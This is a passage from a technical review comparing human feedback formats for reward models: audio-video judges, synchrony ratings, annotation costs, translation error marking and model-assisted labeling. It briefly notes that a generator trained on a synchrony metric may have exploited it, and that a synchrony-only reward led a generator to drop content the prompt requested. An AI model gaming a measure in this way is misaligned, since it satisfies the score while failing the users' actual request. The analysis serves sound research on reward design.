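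Huang and colleagues trained the reward model from the omni model Qwen3-Omni to score both clips from 1 to 10 on each quality, explain the scores, and name a winner. They first trained it on 4,390 easy pairs with answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a pilot study, Gemini agreed with people on 80% of easy pairs but only 60% of hard ones. For hard pairs, they therefore kept only the Gemini answers that matched the annotator's choice and reasons, which were fewer than half.

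#### How the reasons enter the reward

In the last stage, the model practises on the hard pairs and earns

reward = ½ × (1 if it picks the annotator's clip, otherwise 0) + ½ × (share of the named qualities on which it scores that clip higher).

Suppose an annotator picks clip 1 for its consistency and its sound. Each cell below gives the model's scores for clips 1 and 2.

| Model's choice | Consistency | Sound | Reward |
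|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 8 and 6 | 8 and 5 | ½ + ½ = 1 |
| Clip 1 | 8 and 6 | 7 and 7 | ½ + ¼ = 0.75 |
| Clip 1 | 5 and 6 | 6 and 7 | ½ + 0 = 0.5 |
| Clip 2 | 8 and 6 | 8 and 5 | 0 + ½ = 0.5 |

A tie on a named quality earns no credit. Using the annotator's reasons allows partial credit, where a plain choice would be scored all or nothing, and discourages the model from guessing the winner for reasons the annotator didn't have.

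However, they don't record where the losing clip was better. An annotator who prefers bicycle guide A can name its steps and its narration, but has no reason to mention guide B's sharper picture. The reward doesn't count qualities that nobody named, so a model that scores the winner higher on everything still receives the full reward. The reward therefore does nothing to correct the halo effect. In the one complete answer that the paper prints, the winner scores higher on all five qualities.

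#### Agreement with people

Huang and colleagues tested the model on 1,150 new pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each method agreed with people's choices. The combined score gives equal weight to seven automatic measures of picture, sound, match with the prompt and fit. CLAP measures only how well the sound matches the prompt, and wasn't one of the seven.

| Method | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | New generators | All |
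|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven automatic scores combined | 67.0 | 58.0 | 52.4 | 58.7 |
| CLAP alone | 51.3 | 52.0 | 66.2 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni before this training | 63.3 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 57.8 |
| VA-Judger | 76.3 | 66.0 | 63.4 | 68.4 |

An overall lead of nearly ten points on 1,150 pairs is far too large to be due to chance. But it doesn't prove that separate scores must fail, because VA-Judger was trained on thousands of human choices and the combination was trained on none. Using conjoint analysis to fit weights for the seven scores to the same choices would have made the comparison fairer. CLAP's result also suggests that equal weights were a poor guess. On clips from commercial generators such as Veo and Sora, which VA-Judger wasn't trained on, CLAP's narrow score alone did about as well as VA-Judger. CLAP was the best of more than 30 measures on those clips, but chance alone would rarely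 lift any of them much above 55% on 500 pairs.

#### Better clips with worse timing

The researchers then used VA-Judger to train LTX-2 and asked 20 adults to choose among three versions of each of 200 clips. People chose the version trained with VA-Judger, a learned judge, 62.3% of the time. They chose the OmniNFT version, which was trained on automatic scores, 27.6% of the time and the original LTX-2 10.1% of the time.

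The appendix shows that this training used separate rewards for the sound and picture branches. Each branch received VA-Judger's score for its own component. Both branches also received the average of VA-Judger's scores for match with the prompt, consistency and completeness. OmniNFT introduced this division. The results support judging the whole clip and giving each component separate credit, since the winning method did both.

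The training experiments don't show how much the annotators' reasons contributed. Huang and colleagues also trained LTX-2 with the original Qwen3-Omni as the judge, and most measures came out lower than with VA-Judger. That comparison tests the combined effect of the human data and the judge's training. No experiment in the paper or its appendix removes the reasons and keeps the choices, so the choices alone might have worked as well.

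Measured synchrony also got worse after VA-Judger's training, with the error rising from 0.430 in the original LTX-2 to 0.592, while OmniNFT's training lowered it to 0.226. Huang and colleagues point out that OmniNFT was trained directly on this measure and may have learned to exploit it. That could explain why OmniNFT's error is so low, but not why theirs rose. It may have risen because consistency was only a third of the shared reward, so a clip could offset poor timing by following the prompt more closely.

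On the hard pairs, people preferred the clip that was better synchronised by this measure only 49.2% of the time, no better than chance. Either timing rarely decided their choices, perhaps because they didn't notice it or cared more about other things, or the measure is poor at detecting the errors that people hear and see.

### Rating the fit on its own

A developer can distinguish these possibilities by asking people about synchrony directly. *SyncReward* (Guan, Ba and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings for about 80,000 clips from eight generators. Annotators first decided whether the sound was related to the picture. If it was, they rated the timing as 0 (clearly off), 1 (partly aligned) or 2 (well aligned), ignoring the quality of the clip and whether it followed the prompt. *Omni-Reward* also collects judgments under a stated criterion. Data collected this way can show that one clip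 has better timing while the other has a better picture.

Even this narrow question has no clear answer for many clips. On the 1,000 test clips, two annotators gave the same rating only 52% to 55% of the time, and agreement corrected for chance was 0.23, where 1 is perfect. But one said "clearly off" and the other "well aligned" in only about 2% of cases. Most disagreements therefore involved the middle of the scale, and averaging three ratings removes some of that noise.

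The reward model first learned from 2.2 million unrated real clips to match each half-second of picture with the sound from the same moment. It then learned to predict the human ratings. Its correlation with people's ratings was 0.61 with only the first stage, 0.41 with only the second, and 0.78 with both. A model can learn what good timing looks like from real videos, but it learns which of a generator's errors bother people from the ratings.

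The finished model ordered pairs of clips the same way people did 83.6% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with VA-Judger's 68.4%, because Guan and colleagues counted only pairs whose average ratings differed by at least 0.75 on the three-level scale. Synchformer, the model behind the DeSync measure, scored between 60% and 71% on the same test, depending on the type of sound. It did worst on speech, where people easily notice mismatched lips.

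That suggests the automatic measure was part of the problem in the VA-Judger results. A training experiment points the same way. Guan and colleagues trained one copy of LTX-2.3 with Synchformer as the reward and another with SyncReward:

| Reward in training | Synchrony error (DeSync) | Human preference score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.327 | 32.3% |
| Synchformer | 0.185 | 45.0% |
| SyncReward | 0.187 | 65.8% |

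The two trained models have nearly the same synchrony error, but people clearly preferred the one trained on human ratings. A developer who looked only at the automatic measure would have seen almost no difference between them. The paper marks the preference scores as provisional, so the exact gap may change.

Zhu and colleagues recommend also checking such measures by shifting a clip's sound by a known amount. The shift doesn't change the quality of the picture or the sound, so a reliable measure of timing should respond to it and a measure of quality should not.

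#### A good fit with something missing

Rewarding only the fit between sound and picture can lead a model to leave out things the user asked for. In one of Guan and colleagues' examples, the prompt asked for a singer with an instrument. After training, the singer's voice matched the picture much better, and the score rose from 0.62 to 1.63 out of 2, but the instrument was gone. A reward for synchrony alone doesn't penalize this omission, because a missing instrument can't be out of sync. The researchers conclude that developers should combine this reward with others that preserve what the user asked for.

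Text with pictures raises the same problem, except that timing isn't involved. In a longer bicycle guide with a picture beside each step, each picture should show the step next to it. A developer could swap two of the pictures to test whether a judge notices the mismatch. Separate scores for text and pictures would stay the same, because each sentence and picture would be as good as before, but a reader trying to follow the guide would get stuck.

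## What richer feedback costs and when it pays

Detailed judgments usually take longer than overall choices, so a developer with a fixed budget can collect fewer of them. Published measurements of the extra time vary, mainly because researchers have timed different amounts of work.

### What the annotators were timed on

Wu and colleagues report that marking errors and comparing answers each took about six minutes per question, or $1.65 at $16.50 an hour. In that time, a worker marking errors read only one answer, classified each error, noted what was missing, and rewrote the answer to fix everything. A worker comparing answers read four answers to the same question and judged all six pairs.

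The time spent was therefore equal per question, but not per answer or per judgment. In six minutes, an annotator could give detailed feedback on one answer or make six comparisons among four answers. The six comparisons overlap, though, since the results of some can follow from the others. Someone who ranks four answers consistently and without ties picks one of 24 possible orders, so the six comparisons together carry at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits, not 6.

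Most developers collect one comparison per question, and this study doesn't show that marking errors would be as quick. A single comparison would probably take more than one minute, because the worker still has to read the question and the source passages, but well under six. But some of the error-marking time went into rewriting, which a developer could leave out.

CH-Wang and colleagues timed both formats on pairs of long answers. A plain choice took 419 seconds on average, and a choice with highlighted passages and reasons took 455 seconds, only 9% more. Annotators highlighted about ten passages per pair and ticked nearly four reasons for each. They could hardly have done all that in 36 extra seconds, so marking probably replaced some of the work of deciding. The researchers similarly explain that people who choose between two difficult answers already have to work out their reasons.

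The same overhead would matter much more on short outputs. Minni and colleagues' raters took about 9.5 seconds to choose between two captions, so adding 36 seconds would make each comparison take nearly five times as long.

Annotation time also adds up when annotators judge each quality in a separate task. Collins and colleagues recorded how long people took to compare two images overall and on each of eight attributes. The last column below is the time per answer divided by the share of answers that weren't "unsure".

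| Judgment | Seconds per answer | Unsure | Seconds per definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 52.7 | 49.5% | 104 |
| Distorted | 56.1 | 31.3% | 82 |
| Photorealistic | 19.4 | 37.5% | 31 |
| Bright | 18.4 | 43.6% | 33 |
| Visually compelling | 16.2 | 63.6% | 45 |
| Captivating | 20.2 | 62.5% | 54 |
| Chaotic | 24.1 | 73.9% | 92 |
| Disturbing | 19.2 | 83.2% | 114 |
| Funny | 12.8 | 98.6% | 914 |

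All eight attributes together took 186 seconds, 3.5 times as long as the overall judgment. The quickest question took the most annotator time per definite answer, about 15 minutes, because annotators answered "unsure" for nearly every pair. That answer can be informative if it means that two images are equally good, but a developer learns little from getting it so often.

When Collins and colleagues compared reward models by annotation cost, they assumed that every label cost the same, but labeling an attribute took 23 seconds on average, less than half as long as an overall judgment. Correcting this wouldn't put attribute labels ahead in their main experiment, because the model trained on overall scores also did better with the same number of images.

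### Evidence from machine translation

Researchers have compared feedback formats longest in machine translation, where the annual WMT evaluation has relied on human judgments since 2006. Its organisers want to rank translation systems rather than train them, so they value a format that separates better systems from worse ones at low cost.

The most detailed format in common use is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Annotators mark each error, classify it as a problem of accuracy, fluency, style and so on, and rate it as major or minor. A formula then turns the errors into a score. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler format, ESA. Annotators mark errors as major or minor without classifying them by type, then give the passage an overall score from 0 to 100.

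The typical ESA annotator took 34 seconds per passage and the typical MQM annotator 49. MQM also requires trained experts, who earned twice as much per hour in this study, so it cost nearly three times as much per passage. Even so, the two formats ranked systems equally well, each matching an earlier, more thorough MQM campaign on 74 of 78 pairs of systems.

The annotators' overall scores also agreed better with that campaign than scores calculated from their error marks did. Marking errors seems to have helped mainly by making the overall scores more careful. Gunjal and colleagues similarly found that rubrics worked better when the judge read the whole list of criteria and gave one overall score.

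But ESA was worse at locating errors. The researchers replaced part of some translations with random words to check that annotators were paying attention. ESA annotators gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time, compared with 78% for MQM, but they marked the damaged words only 56% of the time, compared with 76% for MQM. A developer who wants to reward individual sentences needs those marks, so choosing ESA to save money could be a mistake. Different people used the two formats, which may explain some of these differences.

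#### Choosing without marking

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same professional translators use three formats: MQM on one translation at a time, MQM on two translations side by side, and a simple comparison of two translations on a five-point scale. They estimate that the simple comparison costs about a third less than MQM.

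Annotators marked errors much more consistently when they saw two translations together. When both translations contained the same error, annotators marked it the same way in 68% of cases for Chinese to English, up from 27% when they saw translations one at a time. For English to German, the share rose from 45% to 79%. Annotators also agreed most on which translation was better when they marked the two side by side.

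The plain choice produced the most ties, and Song and colleagues warn that it can miss subtle differences. Yet eight of the ten pairs of systems they tested differed significantly (p < 0.05) under the plain choice, compared with six under each kind of MQM. Ten pairs are too few to show that the plain choice is better at detecting differences, and a significant difference shows only that annotators consistently favoured one system, which may not be the better one. Still, these results give little reason to pay for error marking when the only question is which system people prefer.

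#### Sharing the reading

Annotators can also save time by marking several outputs at once. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, showed professional translators between one and four Japanese translations of the same English source. With three on the screen, the time per translated passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 20 points out of 100 to 17.

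Some of the time saved came from marking less. Annotators marked 1.5 errors per passage instead of 1.9, and the time per marked error fell by only 13%. The saving also depended on the source material:

| Source | One translation | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News text | 81 s | 51 s | 43 s | 58 s |
| Screenshots of social media posts | 55 s | 39 s | 56 s | 43 s |
| Short narrated videos | 100 s | 87 s | 71 s | 85 s |

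Here the source contained pictures or sound, but every output was text. Annotators can't watch three videos at once, so showing outputs together should save less time when the outputs are videos.

The choice of annotators can matter more than the format, because paying for a more detailed format doesn't help much if the annotators miss most of the errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (RATE, 2026) compares errors marked by highly skilled professional translators with those marked in a WMT campaign that used ESA. It reports that the professionals found 90% of the errors the campaign's annotators had marked, but the campaign's annotators found only 21% of the errors the professionals had marked.

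### Detail that training throws away

Developers sometimes collect detailed feedback and then don't use it. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives Meta's Llama 3 as an example. Annotators marked the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta then treated the top two grades as the same in training and discarded pairs with the bottom two. Dropping near ties may be reasonable, since their labels are the least reliable, but the annotators had still spent time on them.

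#### Putting a number on "slightly better"

Liu and colleagues propose turning each grade into a number Z, the share of people who would choose output A. A clear win for A is 1, "slightly better" might be 0.75, and a tie is 0.5. If d is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss becomes

loss = −Z log σ(d) − (1 − Z) log σ(−d).

The slope of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − Z, so training stops widening the gap once the model's predicted probability reaches Z. For "slightly better", that happens at d = log 3, or about 1.10. With an ordinary label, Z is 1, which the predicted probability never reaches, so training keeps widening the gap.

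Grades also reduce the effect of chance. Suppose 80% of people would choose A. One random person's choice, recorded as 1 or 0, averages 0.8 and has a variance of 0.16. If people can also call a tie, recorded as 0.5, they might do so 40% of the time and choose A the other 60%. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. The researchers prove that, compared with plain choices, grades of this kind never increase a standard measure of how easily a model fits noise.

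The proof assumes that annotators' grades average out to the true share of people who prefer A. To encourage this, the researchers suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that output. Grading this way is harder for annotators than saying which output they like, because they have to predict other people's opinions.

In their experiments, the accuracy of a small Llama reward model on RewardBench rose from 76.7% with plain choices to 80.2% with three grades and 81.0% with five. A Gemma model improved from 82.4% to 85.8% with either three or five grades. These grades were simulated rather than given by annotators. A larger reward model supplied a probability for each pair, and the researchers drew labels at random so that they averaged out to that probability. The experiment shows that grades help if people use them as the theory assumes, but it didn't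 test whether people do. Wang and colleagues used grades from people, which improved RewardBench scores by only about one point.

#### Averaging can waste a fine scale

A finer scale can also lose its value when developers combine several people's answers. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, with answers from −5 to 5. They used some people's answers to predict the distribution of other people's answers.

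The simple method estimates the share of people who answered, say, 2 or lower by counting how many sampled people did. It ignores whether someone answered 2 or −5, even though the exact answer can help predict other people's answers. For example, if someone who usually gives very low scores answers −1, other people's answers are probably higher. A small neural network trained on the full answers could use such patterns.

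On a two-point scale, the network needed almost as many people as the simple method to predict equally well. It needed 44% fewer on a five-point scale and 54% fewer on the original eleven-point scale. With losses like those used in reward model training, the reduction on a five-point scale was 29%.

The network first needs training data from additional people. In the researchers' example, a project with 10,000 questions and 20 people per question would collect 200,000 scores for simple averaging. With the network, it would collect 140,000 scores plus 20,000 for training, or 20% fewer in total. Most developers collect far fewer than 20 judgments per item, though, and the same people rarely judge everything. The study also didn't train a language model, so it shows that the network reduces the number of scores needed to estimate opinions, but not yet the number needed to improve outputs.

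### A break-even test

A developer can compare the value of an extra question with the value of spending the same time on more overall choices. Suppose an overall choice takes t₀ seconds and gives I₀ bits about whatever the developer wants to know. A further question takes another t₁ seconds and adds I₁ bits, and training uses a share u of them. The question is worth asking if

u × I₁ / t₁ > I₀ / t₀.

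Equivalently, t₁ / t₀ must be less than u × I₁ / I₀. If the detailed format needs more expensive annotators, the developer should replace the times with costs.

The simplified bicycle guides again have three equally important components, and the better guide is the one with the better version of at least two. The developer wants to know which picture is better. If 5% of overall choices are wrong, the chosen guide has the better picture 72.5% of the time, so the choice gives I₀ = 1 − H(0.725) = 0.15 bits about the picture.

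The annotator then answers "Which picture is better?" and is wrong 10% of the time, independently of any mistake in the overall choice. This answer and the overall choice favour the same guide in 68% of cases, and the answer is then right 96% of the time. In the other 32%, it is right 77% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is

0.68 × H(0.96) + 0.32 × H(0.77) = 0.41 bits.

Together, the two answers therefore give 0.59 bits, of which the picture question adds 0.44. With 30% wrong answers, it adds only 0.10 bits. The table shows the longest time worth spending on the question if an overall choice takes 52.7 seconds, as it did for Collins and colleagues' annotators.

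| Wrong picture answers | Added information | Limit if training uses all of it | Limit if training uses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 bits | 151 s (2.9 × t₀) | 76 s (1.4 × t₀) |
| 30% | 0.10 bits | 33 s (0.63 × t₀) | 17 s (0.31 × t₀) |

At a 10% error rate, even a question as slow as the one about distortion (56.1 seconds) would be worthwhile in both columns. At 30%, only a quick question like the one about brightness (18.4 seconds) would be worthwhile, and only if training used all the information. Tripling the error rate cuts the longest time a question can take and still be worthwhile by more than three quarters, so a developer should measure errors in a small pilot before buying thousands of labels.

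If the halo effect is as strong as in the earlier example, where half of the answers just copy the overall choice, the question adds 0.30 bits. It is then worth asking if it takes up to twice as long as an overall choice.

These limits apply to a developer who wants to know about pictures. The extra question would be much harder to justify for predicting which guide people will pick. The test also gives each bit of information the same value whichever pair of guides it is about, which may not be right if the developer already has plenty of similar pairs.

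### What each format adds

Each format below adds something different to an overall choice. The cost figures come from different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Format | What it adds | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded preference | How clearly one output wins | Same reading, with more options to choose from | People use the grades differently, and training often drops them |
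| Choice plus named reasons | Which qualities favoured the winner | 9% more time on long answers, including marked passages | Usually leaves out where the loser was better |
| One comparison per attribute | A winner for each quality | 13 to 56 seconds per attribute for images | Halo effect, and the list may omit what matters |
| Marked errors | Where the faults are | 34 to 49 seconds per translated passage | Annotators miss errors and mark different ones |
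| Written correction | What a better output looks like | Six minutes per answer, including marking errors | Hard to do for pictures and sound |
| Rubric graded by a model | A verdict on each criterion | No annotator time per output once the rubric exists | Grader's mistakes, and anything missing from the rubric |

A written correction is the only format here that shows how to fix a fault. Correcting an answer takes less time than writing one. Wu and colleagues cite about 15 minutes for a person to write an answer to the same kind of question. Fixing a blurred picture or a hurried narration by hand takes editing skills that most annotators lack. CH-Wang and colleagues had the language model do the rewriting, and the computing this took was negligible next to the annotators' time.

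Rubrics are expensive when people apply them. In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers took more than twice as long to score one document with a rubric as to choose between two documents. Rubrics make economic sense mainly when a model does the grading and people only write or check the criteria.

#### Asking which feature mattered

Collecting reasons takes less effort if people give only one. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) adds feature queries to comparisons, so after choosing, the person also says which feature was most responsible for the choice.

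Suppose an annotator comparing the simplified guides makes no mistakes, picks A, and answers such a query by naming at random one of the components on which A is better. If the annotator names the picture, the developer knows that A has the better picture. If the annotator names the steps, the probability that A has the better picture falls from 3/4 to 5/8, because the annotator might have named the picture if A's were better. On average, the choice and the answer together give 0.36 bits about the picture, compared with 0.19 for the choice alone.

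An accurate answer to "Which picture is better?" would give a full bit about the pictures, so a developer who knows that pictures are the problem would learn more by asking about them directly. The feature query gives 0.36 bits about each of the pictures, the steps and the narration, so it suits a developer who doesn't yet know which component to investigate. The answer still doesn't show how much the named feature mattered.

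### When the detail has been worth buying

CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment is the clearest success at nearly equal effort, since 9% more annotation time led to a model that people clearly preferred. The clearest failure is Collins and colleagues' first experiment, where adding attributes made predictions worse even before accounting for the extra effort. The differences between the two suggest when richer feedback is likely to be worth collecting.

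One condition for richer feedback to be worthwhile is that outputs are often good in one way and bad in another. Otherwise the overall choice already shows which output is better on each quality. Conflicts between picture and sound quality were common in Zhang and colleagues' clips. Long answers can also be mixed, and CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators disliked about five passages in each one.

People also have to judge the detail reliably. Guan and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about timing, and averaging three ratings per clip tripled the number of judgments. Low agreement was less of a problem for CH-Wang and colleagues, because fixing one fault doesn't require finding them all. Wu and colleagues' sentence-level rewards depend more on annotators marking every fault, because training treats an unmarked sentence as correct.

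The developer must also ask about the right qualities, as Collins and colleagues' second experiment showed. To find them, CH-Wang and colleagues ran a pilot in which three annotators explained in their own words what they liked and disliked in 100 answers. The researchers turned these explanations into 39 reasons for the main study's annotators to choose from. A pilot like this costs little compared with collecting thousands of labels on the wrong qualities.

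Finally, richer feedback is worth collecting only if training uses the detail. Training used CH-Wang and colleagues' corrected answers, but not the grades collected for Llama 3. A developer who plans to reduce all feedback to "chosen" and "rejected" would usually do better to buy more overall choices instead.

### Cheaper labels from model graders

Both plain and detailed feedback can be far cheaper when an AI model grades outputs instead of people. *RLTHF* (2025) starts with GPT-4o's choices between answers and then has people label a small, targeted share of the pairs. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, human labels for 6% of pairs raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On a dataset of summaries, human labels for 7% of pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%.

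This makes overall choices much cheaper, so detailed human feedback has to add more information to justify its cost. It also changes which pairs people should see, because time spent on a pair the model already judges correctly is mostly wasted, whether people give an overall choice or detailed feedback.

Having people check a model's error marks saves little time, because they still have to read the output. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), a model marked possible errors before ESA annotators started. The time per passage fell only from 58 to 52 seconds. The time per marked error fell more, from 71 to 31 seconds, as the number of marked errors rose from 0.5 to 1.6 per passage. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports that checking marks from automatic systems took 12% less time than marking from scratch for Chinese to English, and 2% less for English to German.

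The model's marks can also influence the people checking them. Annotators in the AI-assisted study agreed more with one another, which the paper takes as a sign of better quality, but people who start from the same marks will agree more even if the marks are wrong. The annotators rarely marked errors in passages where the model had found none. The paper concludes that the model misses little and that skipping such passages could save up to 24% of the budget, but the annotators may instead have trusted the model and stopped looking.

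*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* gives reason to take that possibility seriously. Two automatic error detectors, one of them based on GPT-4o, found 81% to 85% of the errors that the WMT campaign's annotators had marked, but only 33% to 44% of those marked by the highly skilled professionals. The share of errors a detector appears to find therefore depends on whose annotations it is checked against. Newer models probably find more errors, but a developer measuring how many would face the same problem.

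More annotators won't correct this kind of mistake if they all see the same marks. A developer can measure it by having skilled annotators mark a random sample of outputs, including some in which the model marked no errors, without seeing the model's marks. If they find many errors in the outputs the model left unmarked, then skipping those outputs saved money but missed the errors that people were most needed to find.
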